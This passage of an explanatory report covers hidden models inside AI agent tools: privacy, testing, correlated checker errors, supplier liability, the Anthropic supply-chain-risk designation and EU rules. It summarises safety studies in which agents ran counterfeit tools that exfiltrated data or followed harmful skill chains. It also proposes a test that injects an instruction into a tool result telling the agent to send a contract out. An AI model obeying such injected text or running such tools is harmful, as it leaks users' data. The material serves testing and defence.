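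| Run the tool's model locally | It stays on the operator's machines for that step | Hardware, maintenance and possibly weaker results |
| Drop the tool | That tool's companies receive nothing | The lost function |

*Redaction* works better for the translator than for the parser. The operator's software can replace the supplier's name with a placeholder before translation and restore it afterwards, but it can't remove the liability terms, because they need translating. Software has to read a scan before it can redact it, and ToolMinimize doesn't yet handle images.

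*Restricting arguments* works best when the rule is simple, such as a maximum length for translations. Blocking every call that contains sensitive data is too strict. In Li and Xu's comparison, such a filter let only 3% of tasks through, though nearly all of them contained highly sensitive data.

A *contract* can name the companies permitted to receive the data and require each one not to retain it or train on it. Forbidding all onward transfer would stop the translator from working, since its vendor has no model of its own. LiveKit, which gives developers access to other companies' models, already drops providers that won't agree to zero retention and no training. Zed's *AI Privacy* describes similar agreements for the company's code editor, except for models whose providers insist on storing data, such as Anthropic's most capable ones. The operator can't easily check whether anyone keeps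 these promises, so a contract mostly helps to settle who is liable after a leak. Data protection law may require one anyway if the text contains personal data.

*Running the parser locally* keeps the page image away from two companies. But the operator has to test the local model's accuracy on its own scans and buy or rent suitable hardware, which costs the same even when few contracts arrive. The extracted text still goes to the agent's model provider and perhaps to other tools.

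*Dropping the translator* may be a smaller loss than it seems, because the agent's own model already receives the German clause and can probably translate it without adding a recipient. The operator would lose the vendor's glossary and any advantage in translation quality, but it can measure that advantage on old contracts before deciding. The change would cut the number of companies that can receive text through the tools from ten to five. On the same assumptions as before, the yearly chance of at least one breach would fall from 18% to 10%. Also using a local parser would reduce the figures to three companies and 6%.

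Those three are the search vendor, its model provider and the embedding model's provider. The operator can remove company names and exact amounts from each search query, since a question about normal liability terms can usually be answered without them.

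## Testing an agent whose tools contain other models

Dropping the translator or sending it less text changes what the agent's model reads, so the operator has to retest the agent. The operator also has to retest it when a model inside a tool changes, but may not know about the change.

A test result applies to the *configuration* tested, which consists of the agent's own model, its instructions, its tools and settings, and every model that those tools call. Suppose the contract agent handles 48 of 50 test contracts correctly. The vision model that read those contracts contributed to the score, even if the operator can't name it. If the parser's vendor switches to another vision model the next day, the operator only has evidence from a similar agent, because the current configuration hasn't been tested.

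### Gaps between the companies' tests

The vision model's developer probably tested it without this parser or this agent. The parser's vendor probably tested the parser on sample documents, without an agent that decides when to call it and what to do with the text. When the provider updates the vision model, nobody is required to rerun the operator's tests.

Public documents describe little safety testing of whole agents. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, looked for information on 30 widely used agents and found agent-specific safety documentation for only four. Developers had published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30. They may have run tests that they didn't publish, but a buyer who sees only the model's documentation may be falsely reassured about the agent.

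Parts that pass their own tests can also fail when combined. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, studied agents that update their own memory, prompts, skills and tools. They took pairs of updates and ran each task with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. They kept only the pairs for which the agent was safe with neither update and with each one alone, and for which each update alone left it as useful as before. With both updates active, the agent did something unsafe in 22 of 157 pairs (14%) on a set of banking tasks, and in 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) on a much broader set. Some failures appeared only when three updates were active. None of the updates replaced a model inside a tool, so these rates don't carry over to hidden models. An operator can still use the same four-way comparison for any two changes it controls.

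Two papers, *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) and *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026), prove that individually safe agents can be unsafe in combination. The proofs construct such cases but don't show how common they are.

Changing one model and nothing else can also change the result. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave agents add-on skills that together made it possible to download and run a harmful file, then asked the agents to do so. Claude Haiku 4.5 began the sequence in all 39 trials, Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. Agents complied most often in a control with no skills installed, so the model mattered more than the skills. An operator who tested only with Sonnet would not have learned that Haiku would begin the sequence.

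### How soon a test result expires

Suppose each of the contract agent's seven hidden models has a 5% chance of being replaced in any month, independently of the others. The chance that all seven stay the same for one month is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. For six months it is 0.95⁴², or about 12%.

| Monthly chance of replacement, per model | No change in 1 month | No change in 3 months | No change in 6 months |
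|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | 81% | 66% |
| 5% | 70% | 34% | 12% |
| 10% | 48% | 11% | 1% |

Assuming independence may make the result look worse than it is. If all seven models were always replaced at the same time, the six-month figure at 5% would be 74%. The true figure is probably between the two, since some vendors share providers and providers often retire several models together.

The 5% is an assumption, but it can be compared with a measurement. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints for months. Every hour they sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next words. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggests that something behind the endpoint has changed. The researchers found 37 suspected changes in 42.8 endpoint-years, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate,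 there would be about a 5% chance of seven endpoints all going six months without a change.

The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, so model replacements must be rarer than the suspected changes it finds. Rates differed widely between providers. Fireworks had nine suspected changes in 4.1 endpoint-years, while OpenAI had none in 6.9. No provider confirmed a change, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

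Pinning a model to a fixed version removes one cause of change but doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a Claude model whose identifier, according to Anthropic, always refers to the same weights and configuration. In June the model used its optional reasoning step in 59% of runs, but in a later attempt to reproduce those runs, it used the step every time. The paper recommends recording test dates and reference answers as well as model names.

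### The argument from cascading effects

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that auditors need to study how the parts of an AI system affect each other. Their argument has five premises:

1. **Many hands.** Different organisations control the parts of a deployed system, such as its models, instructions, filters and data sources.
2. **Non-modularity.** The parts can influence each other, so a combination can behave in ways that no part does alone.
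3. **Opacity.** Each organisation can usually see only the parts it manages.
4. **Dynamism.** The parts that run can depend on the input, and agents choose tools as they work.
5. **Audit coverage.** Most audits examine a model or another single part in isolation, or treat the finished application as a black box.

They conclude that existing audits will miss some harmful interactions and fail to explain others. In their example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a crisis response. The exchange leads to a formal report about a moment of stress, even though each part may have worked as designed.

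The contract agent is clearly opaque, because its parser vendor won't name a model, and dynamic, because its translator's router picks a model for each request. The evidence for non-modularity is weaker. Neumann and Singh rely on earlier work and a comparison with blended soup, and they accept that some parts remain separable. Zhang and colleagues measured rates of 14% and 1.5%, which suggest that interactions cause real failures in a minority of combinations, so testing parts separately is still worthwhile.

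Developers do test whole applications, and public benchmarks already run agents with tools. But Neumann and Singh argue that such tests cover the uses developers expect and may miss interactions with systems developers don't know about; a hidden model is one such system.

The number of tests required is a harder problem for the paper's proposal. If each of the seven hidden models has an old and a new version, there are 128 combinations to test, and the operator has no way to request most of them from a vendor's server. The paper suggests research directions, such as tracing data through the points where components meet, but it doesn't give a procedure that an operator could follow today. Its argument that separate tests are insufficient is therefore more convincing than its argument that auditors can trace the whole cascade.

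### Correct outputs from unsafe runs

Even a test of the complete agent can miss harm if it checks only the agent's answers. *SINGED* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) was inspired by a real incident. OpenAI had released a program that removes personal information from text, and someone published a copy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that worked but also installed software to steal data.

The researchers gave agents ordinary tasks, such as redacting a document or converting a table. Each agent could choose among three similarly named programs that produced identical output. Two were harmless, but the third, a *functional counterfeit*, also did something forbidden, such as sending data out, reading an unrelated file or writing outside its folder. The agents could read all the code before running it, and a sandbox recorded what each program did.

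Across 20 models and 1,500 trials, the agents produced the correct output 1,412 times. In 167 of those runs (12%) they used the counterfeit, and an evaluator who saw only the outputs would have passed them all.

Xu and colleagues also prove that no output-only test can do better. If a safe run and an unsafe run have the same request, input and output, an evaluator who sees nothing else has to give them the same score. When both runs are equally likely, the evaluator can identify the unsafe one only half the time. Improving the evaluator therefore can't solve the problem, and someone has to observe the run itself.

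The agents' choices depended heavily on the order of the list. They ran the counterfeit in 162 of 500 trials when it came first, compared with 5 of 1,000 when it came second or third. Telling the agents to compare all three programs often helped, but less when the harmful code was deeper in the program's dependencies. Seven models that had never chosen the counterfeit from the list of three ran it in 55 of 175 trials when it was the only program available, so their earlier record had depended on having a safe alternative.

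The experiment can't show how often real tools behave this way, because every trial included a counterfeit. The contract agent's operator can also observe less than the researchers, who could record everything in their sandbox. If the parser's vendor returned perfect text but violated its agreement by keeping a copy of every page, all 50 test contracts could pass, and the operator's own monitoring wouldn't show the violation.

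### When the checker makes the same mistakes

An operator may use a second model to check a tool's answers. This works only if the checker is right when the tool's model is wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often both models accept the same false statement:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false statements that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors. Suppose the tool's model and the checker judge the same 1,000 false statements about contracts. The tool's model accepts 100 of them and the checker accepts 50.

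| Correlation between errors | False statements both accept | Tool's 100 errors that the checker catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5 | 95 |
| 0.26 | 22 | 78 |
| 0.36 | 29 | 71 |
| 0.69 (highest possible with these error rates) | 50 | 50 |

If the checker is the same model as the one in the tool and gets the same input, it may catch almost nothing.

The two middle values are averages from one of the researchers' experiments on 15 open models, in which simple classifiers read each model's internal activity. The correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Choosing a different family still made little difference. The two models in a pair both accepted 8.9% of false statements when the models came from different families and 9.8% when they came from the same one, and the order was reversed with another type of classifier. Individual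 pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, partly because some models were much more accurate than others. An operator should therefore give a checker's accuracy priority over whether it comes from a different family.

Several studies have measured how often models make the same mistakes. One of them, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Different brand names are therefore weak evidence that two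 models are independent.

Newer models share errors too. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 17 (5.2%). In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test closer to contract review, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

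Adding checkers therefore helps less than it would if their votes were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated the number of independent votes in a panel by dividing the number of judges, k, by 1 + (k − 1) × the average correlation. For nine models from seven families, with an average correlation of 0.39, the result was 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. A ten-judge panel in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had a lower correlation of 0.21 and was worth about 3.5 independent judges.

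The contract agent's operator doesn't know which vision model the parser uses, so it might unknowingly pick the same one as a checker. It can test the checker by comparing the parser's text with the scans by hand to find real errors, then counting how many the checker catches. Artificial errors are easier to produce but less informative, because the checker may catch a planted typing mistake and still misread a blurred word that the parser also misread.

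### A test plan and its costs

The operator can cover much of this with four measures. The costs below are based on 50 test contracts of ten pages each and LlamaParse's highest price, about 5.6 cents a page.

| Measure | When | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Record reported models and versions | Every run | Some setup and storage |
| Replay the 50 contracts | Weekly | $28 a round, or about $1,460 a year, plus fees for the agent's model and other tools |
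| Replace tools' answers with wrong or hostile ones | Monthly, and after any known change | Fees for the agent's model, and staff time to write the answers |
| Run a full retest | When a threshold is crossed | Mostly staff time |

The record should include the date, the settings, the tool's version and any model name the vendor passes on. If the vendor gives no name, the record should say so, because a name that appears later is worth investigating.

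Replaying the contracts requires an answer key. At an hour per contract, a lawyer would need 50 hours to write it, which could easily cost more than years of parser fees. Chauvin and colleagues report that one public project, which tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Their own method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. It requires an endpoint that returns probabilities, as 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter did. It also requires direct access to that endpoint, so it suits vendors better than operators. A vendor could run it continuously and tell its customers when to replay their own tests.

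*Replacing a tool's answers* needs no help from the vendor, because the operator's software can intercept results before they reach the agent's model. One false answer might drop the word "not" from the liability clause, and another might raise the cap from €200,000 to €2 million. A hostile answer could contain an instruction to send the contract to an outside address. The operator then records whether the agent notices the problem, asks a person or acts on the false text. This shows how much damage a bad model could do, whichever model the vendor uses. It is also useful to falsify the answers of two tools at once, since the agent may detect a parser error only when the search results contradict it.

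Thresholds have to allow for ordinary variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier research in which unchanged versions of GPT models gave different answers in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases when asked again. The operator should therefore replay the set several times at the start to measure its normal failure rate.

Suppose the agent normally fails on 5% of contracts and the operator investigates when it fails on six or more of the 50. If failures are independent, this rule gives a false alarm in about 4% of rounds, or roughly two a year. If the true failure rate rises to 15%, one round has a 78% chance of detecting the increase. Detecting changes in rarer errors takes far more pages. The operator would need about 4,500 pages, costing roughly $250 a round, to distinguish a parser that drops "not" on one page in 500 from one that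 does so twice as often, with similar reliability.

As with substitution tests, the operator should repeat the round after one failure and run the full retest after two in a row. If a reported model changes or the agent obeys even one hostile instruction, the operator should go straight to the full retest. The operator can also set a maximum age for results, since at the assumed 5% replacement rate, a three-month-old result has only a one in three chance of describing the current configuration.

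A vendor can test a new model before customers depend on it. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes a process that scores each upgrade for compatibility, then tests it in a sandbox and alongside the old version, with a way to switch back. In the paper's experiment, six faulty upgrades scored just high enough to pass the compatibility check, which is a good reason to keep the later stages.

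### The case for testing only from outside

Someone might object that testers don't need the names of the hidden models, because the operator cares how the agent behaves and a test of the whole agent includes every hidden model. Such a test also covers interactions that separate tests miss, and it works when a vendor refuses to answer questions.

This is largely right for errors that appear in the output. If the parser starts misreading clauses, a weekly replay can reveal it even if nobody knows which model is responsible. Knowing a model's name can also give false confidence, as in the case of the Claude model with the fixed identifier. An operator with a small budget may well gain more from 50 good test contracts than from a long dispute over the name of a vision model.

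The objection fails for harm that doesn't show in the output, such as a provider keeping confidential pages. Outside tests can also miss a model if the translator's router sends it none of the test clauses, and without the vendor's records the operator wouldn't know.

Knowing the models' names also saves time after a failure. Neumann and Singh point out that a black-box test can detect a problem without identifying its cause. If the contract agent's score falls from 48 to 40, the operator could spend days checking its own instructions, the parser, the translator and the search. With a record showing that the parser's model changed on Tuesday, it could check the parser first. Knowing a model's name also lets the operator act on a published warning about that model before the operator's own tests expose the fault.

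## Assigning responsibility along the chain of suppliers

An operator who knows that the parser's model changed on Tuesday knows where to look for the fault, but not who is responsible for the damage. Suppose the new model dropped the word "not" from a liability clause, the agent reported that the clause was normal, and the company signed a contract that later cost it €200,000. The operator chose the parser and decided that no lawyer needed to check the agent's work. The parser's vendor switched models without telling its customers. The model provider released the version that made the error, but it had never seen the agent and may not have known that anyone used its model on contracts.

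Each company controlled one link, and each can plausibly blame another. The problem of many hands affects accountability as well as testing. Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) lists it among four obstacles to holding anyone responsible for harm involving computers. The paper also warns against confusing accountability, which requires someone to explain what happened and answer for it, with liability, which determines who pays. The vendor's insurer could pay the €200,000 without anyone learning why the model misread the clause.

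*Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) examines the problem of assigning responsibility for AI services that several companies supply together. It uses the term *accountability horizon* for the point beyond which a company can't see along its own supply chain. The contract agent's operator can't see past the parser vendor's server. The model provider also has a horizon, because it can see the vendor's account but not the vendor's customers.

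Better visibility might not be enough. Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2023) and found that they often regarded questions about possible harm as a job for someone earlier or later in the chain. The sample is small, but the interviews suggest that people with the relevant information may not consider it their job to act on it.

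### Who should answer for a hidden model

Under the simplest rule, the operator is responsible for everything its agent does. The operator chose the tools, and a user has no practical way to pursue a claim against a model provider they have never heard of. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in 2024, when it held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice from the chatbot on its website.

This rule gives the user someone to complain to, but it can leave the vendor with little reason to prevent the harm. Suppose unannounced model changes cost the operator an average of €10,000 a year, and advance notice would halve that loss. Sending the notices would cost the vendor €500 a year, while the operator would have to spend €8,000 on extra testing to get the same benefit. If the operator bears the losses, it won't spend €8,000 to save €5,000, and the vendor gains nothing by spending €500. If the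 vendor bears the losses, it has a good reason to send the notices. Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) makes the general argument for placing the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. The operator could also pay for the notices, but only if the vendor is willing to sell them and the operator knows that the model changes.

That argument supports a rival rule, under which a company that hides a dependency is responsible for the resulting harm. But it is hard to decide what counts as hiding. The translator's vendor doesn't know which model translated a clause, because it keeps no record. A rule that punished only deliberate concealment would reward vendors for keeping poor records. A vendor could also comply by listing every model it might use, which would tell the operator very little. The rule also doesn't settle who is responsible when a model the vendor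 disclosed fails.

Companies can instead divide responsibility by contract, so that each answers for the part it controls. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it. The operator has no contract with the vision model's provider, so it would have to claim against the parser's vendor, which could then claim against the provider. Software vendors also commonly cap their liability at a year's fees, so an operator that pays €3,000 a year for the parser could recover at most €3,000 of its €200,000 loss.

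The rules work better together. The operator should answer to the user, because the user chose to deal with the operator. A vendor that could have disclosed a model but didn't should reimburse the operator for the resulting loss, because the vendor could have prevented it at little expense. Operators and vendors can settle the remaining cases by contract, such as when a disclosed model fails. This conclusion is based on an argument about incentives, and a court may divide the loss differently.

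### The designation of Anthropic

In 2026 the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The department's contractors then had to find out whether their work used Anthropic's model, Claude, which is a demanding version of the operator's responsibility.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, often through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's terms for the Department of War prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude wasn't safe or reliable enough for such work. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company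 doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. These facts come from the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The dispute was partly about who could see and control each link. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not see the Department's prompts or alter a model after delivery, and the government didn't rebut this. The Department could test each new version before using it, but officials still worried about what Anthropic might have trained into it. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. The Department took this as a sign that the company might interfere, although Anthropic's chief executive later confirmed that it had no objection.

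The Department relied on two laws with different reach.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the law covers | National security systems | Information technology more widely, including products that contain it incidentally |
| Main contract clause | DFARS 252.239-7018 | FAR 52.204-30 |
| Court that reviewed the designation | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
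| Position in late November 2026 | Set aside | In force, with a request for rehearing |

Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It can support wider action, but the designation letter covered only the Department's own purchases, according to Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm. Kilpatrick's *Anthropic Challenges DoW's Supply Chain Risk Designation* counts only one earlier order under this law, against the Swiss cybersecurity company Acronis in September 2025.

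In court, the government described a much narrower ban than Hegseth had announced. Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026) reports that, according to the Justice Department, a contractor could still use Claude under § 3252 for commercial work or for other agencies. The department said a contractor could even use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, because Anthropic would not be a formal subcontractor.

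The answer under § 4713 is less certain. The related clause, FAR 52.204-30, prohibits using a banned source's products "as part of the performance" of a contract, even if the contractor doesn't deliver them to the government. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* warns that an aggressive reading could cover software written with Claude. By the same reasoning, such a reading could also cover a tool that sends one page to Claude and returns plain text.

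### Two courts, two results

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the § 3252 designation and the two public orders. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims by *summary judgment*, which lets a judge decide without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute.

Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing beforehand and exceeded its powers under § 3252. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo, which relied on the idea that Anthropic had secret access to its deployed models. By August the government had backed away from that idea and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) explains that the ruling also set aside the ban on all business with Anthropic and the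 orders of nine agencies. The Department remained free to choose another supplier.

The § 4713 designation stayed in force throughout. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld it by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use, and the majority decided that this doesn't require a bad motive. It found that the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, which had sometimes stopped government users' tasks, gave enough support to the Department's doubts. In Lin's account, the known example involved the CDC, the public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version.

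The majority wasn't persuaded by Anthropic's lack of access to deployed models either, because the company shapes each new version and the Department can't keep using old ones forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at deceptive, subversive acts, and wrote that it doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The two rulings are compatible on the statutes because the definitions differ, but the courts disagreed about motive. Lin found retaliation for speech, while the appeals court found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association, argues that the appeals ruling turns a defence against foreign espionage into a way to pressure suppliers. That is an industry view, but it is fairly clear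 that a provider's openly stated terms of use can now make it a prohibited source, so contractors may have to search their tools for that provider's model at short notice.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) judged on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the court probably would, because it had reversed similar rulings before. Until it does, contractors have to treat the § 4713 designation as valid.

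### What contractors had to sign

The law requires officials to consider less intrusive measures before excluding a supplier. The appeals court accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" and avoid a "granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Contractors then had to do much of that inquiry themselves.

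By July, contractors were receiving requests from several sources, which Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) describes as a patchwork. Some offices sent a form with boxes for "does" and "does not" use Anthropic products. At least one form was worded so unclearly that a contractor could arguably have ticked either box. Other requests were long questionnaires about whether any supplier further down the chain used Anthropic's products and whether the contractor planned to adopt them later. Some large contractors wrote their own forms for their subcontractors. One version let subcontractors either certify that a comprehensive audit of internal systems and lower-tier vendors had found no Anthropic products or attach a plan to remove them by a fixed date.

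These demands can exceed what the contractor owes. Under FAR 52.204-30, a contractor must make a reasonable inquiry, report any prohibited use within three business days of finding it and, within ten, submit a plan to deal with it. Subcontractors at every level have the same duties (Mayer Brown, March 2026). But the clause defines a reasonable inquiry as a search of information the company already has and doesn't require an audit. Some of the contracts in question didn't contain the clause. Wiley noted in April that the government had not issued an exclusion order under the 2018 Act, and in July Mayer Brown wrote only that the designation "may" trigger the clause's duties.

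The questionnaires often cited the False Statements Act, which makes it a crime to knowingly make false statements to the federal government. An honest mistake about a supplier's model is not a lie, but a contractor that certifies an audit it never carried out has made a false statement about its own conduct, even if no tool turns out to use Claude.

### What a contractor could truthfully certify

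Suppose a defence contractor owns the contract agent and uses it to perform a contract with the Department. The agent's own model comes from another company, and the earlier search for hidden models found no mention of Anthropic. The evidence still supports different statements about each tool.

| Tool | What the contractor can say | What it can't say |
|---|---|---|
| Memory store | The code names another company's model, and no recorded request went to Anthropic | That no request ever went to Anthropic outside the recorded period |
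| Web search | The vendor says its summaries come from another company's model | Which model ranks the pages |
| Document parser | The only model provider on the vendor's list is not Anthropic | Which model reads the pages |
| Translator | The vendor says that none of its three candidate models is Claude | Which model handled past requests, or whether the router has added another |

The parser needs particular care because a provider's name may not identify who developed its models. Amazon and Google sell access to Claude through their cloud services, so a list that names only one of them doesn't rule out that the parser uses Claude. A contractor using Localize, whose engines include Claude, could not certify that Claude is absent unless Localize had switched it off for that contractor.

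Some questionnaires use the phrase "integrated with" Anthropic technology, which is unclear when applied to derived models. It may or may not cover a tool built on Ai2's DR Tulu, which probably learned partly from Claude's text. The contractor should ask for a definition or state its own, for example by limiting its answer to models that receive requests during the work.

Absolute statements also become less reliable as the number of tools grows. If a contractor collects "no Claude" answers from 50 vendors, and each answer has an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all 50 are right is 36%. A certificate that nobody in the chain uses Claude would probably be false, even if almost every vendor answered correctly.

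Mayer Brown advises contractors not to certify more than they have verified. In a careful statement about this agent, the contractor would give the contract and the date of the search, say that it found no use of Anthropic's models in its own code and traffic, attach the vendors' answers, and add that the parser's vendor had declined to name its model. If the customer rejects the statement, the contractor can replace the parser or ask the customer to accept in writing that the parser's model is unknown. Either option is safer than a blanket denial.

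### Duties under EU law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides a more orderly way to pass responsibility down a chain, though only for personal data. Under the GDPR, a *controller* decides why and how to use personal data, and a *processor* handles the data on the controller's behalf. The contract agent's operator will usually be a controller, because contracts contain people's names and signatures. The parser's vendor will usually be the operator's processor, and the vision model's provider will usually be a subprocessor.

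Article 28 regulates each step:

1. The vendor needs the operator's written permission before it uses a subprocessor. The permission can be specific to one company or general. If it is general, the vendor must announce each planned change so that the operator can object.
2. The vendor must put the same data protection duties into its contract with the subprocessor.
3. If the subprocessor fails in those duties, the vendor remains fully liable to the operator.

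This approach combines the competing solutions to the accountability problem. The operator remains accountable to the people whose data it holds, but it can claim against the vendor it chose and need not pursue a provider further up the chain.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, concluded in Opinion 22/2024 that controllers should always have the name, address and contact person of every processor and subprocessor in the chain readily available, however low the risk. They must also check that these companies offer sufficient guarantees, more thoroughly when the risk is higher. They can start from information the processor supplies, and they don't have to demand a copy of every contract along the chain.

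Under that opinion, if the text contains personal data, the operator needs the names of both the translator vendor's router and the providers behind it. A new provider should not receive any of that data until the operator has had a chance to object. But the duty applies to companies, so Article 28 doesn't specifically require anyone to tell the operator when the same provider replaces its model, even though the new model can give very different results.

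Article 25 of the EU's AI Act deals more directly with components. It applies to *high-risk* systems, which include those that rank job applicants. Reviewing purchasing contracts is probably not high-risk, but if the same company built an agent to screen applicants, the parser that reads their CVs would be part of a high-risk system. The system's provider, which the Act holds responsible for its compliance, would need a written agreement with the parser's vendor. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

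An operator also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially changes one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. For example, an operator that used its contract agent on job applications would take on the provider's duties. The original provider would then have to cooperate and share information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

Article 25 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that EU negotiators agreed in 2026 delay its duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The provider clearly needs a written agreement with the parser's vendor, but it's unclear from the text whether the provider also needs one with the company behind the vision model.

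### Contract terms that fill the gaps

An operator that wants to know about models, and not only about companies that handle personal data, has to put that in its contracts.

| Term | What the vendor agrees to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Naming models | List each model, its version and the company that runs it, and record which one answers each request | A router may change its models without telling the vendor |
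| Notice of change | Announce a new model or provider 30 days ahead, and let the operator leave without penalty | The vendor may get less than 30 days' notice itself |
| Audit | Share test results and records, or admit an independent inspector | The right may stop at the vendor and exclude its suppliers |
| Onward transfer | Send data only to named companies, under the same limits on storage and training | The operator can't easily detect a breach |
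| Incident notice | Report a breach or serious model fault within 24 hours of learning of it | Delays add up along the chain |

The last weakness is slow breach reporting, and the delay is easy to underestimate. If a provider behind the translator's router discovers a breach, it tells the router company, which tells the translator's vendor, which tells the operator. If each company has 24 hours to pass on the news, the operator may not hear until three days after the provider discovered the breach. With 72 hours each, it could take nine days.

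The contract could also give the vendor a stronger reason to disclose by raising its liability cap for losses caused by a model it failed to name. The vendor could avoid the extra liability by naming its models. If it didn't, an operator with a €200,000 loss might recover more than a year's fees.

### Why a small buyer may not get these terms

A vendor that earns €3,000 a year from a customer has little reason to negotiate. Ten hours of a lawyer's time at €300 an hour would use up that revenue. A special notice period for one customer is also awkward when thousands of others use the same service. And a vendor can't safely promise more than its model provider has promised it.

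Pressure can also come from customers. JD Supra's *Don't Panic! How Federal Contractors Should Navigate the Anthropic Designation* describes thousands of small and midsize defence subcontractors that adopted Claude after the government had encouraged them to use commercial AI, and then faced the cost of replacing it with no budget or timetable. Some may be entitled to recover those costs, but they have to document them first. These subcontractors may have to give their customer a full list of the models their suppliers use, without being able to make the suppliers disclose them.

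Large customers don't always get the contract terms they want either. The Department of War had offered Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million and still couldn't get the term it wanted. It could turn to other vendors, but a small company that depends on one specialised parser may not have an alternative.

Some protection doesn't depend on bargaining power. Article 28 applies to customers of every size, so a vendor that handles personal data for EU businesses should already have terms on subprocessors, audits and liability in its standard agreement. Product settings can replace other terms, as when a LlamaParse customer pins a dated version instead of negotiating a notice period.

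A small buyer can compare vendors' standard terms before choosing a tool, and ask for one or two inexpensive promises instead of all five. Notice of model changes is a good first request, because the vendor can email all its customers at once and the operator learns when to repeat its tests. If the vendor refuses, the buyer can keep its most sensitive contracts out of the tool.

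## Recording model dependencies under the official guidance

Once a vendor has named its models, the operator has to record the names in a form that other people and programs can use. For ordinary software, the usual form is a *software bill of materials* (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's components and how they depend on each other. In 2026 government agencies published guidance on what an SBOM should contain, first for AI systems and then for software in general. An operator can follow both documents when recording hidden models, although some of the facts have no obvious place in either.

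### How an operator uses an SBOM

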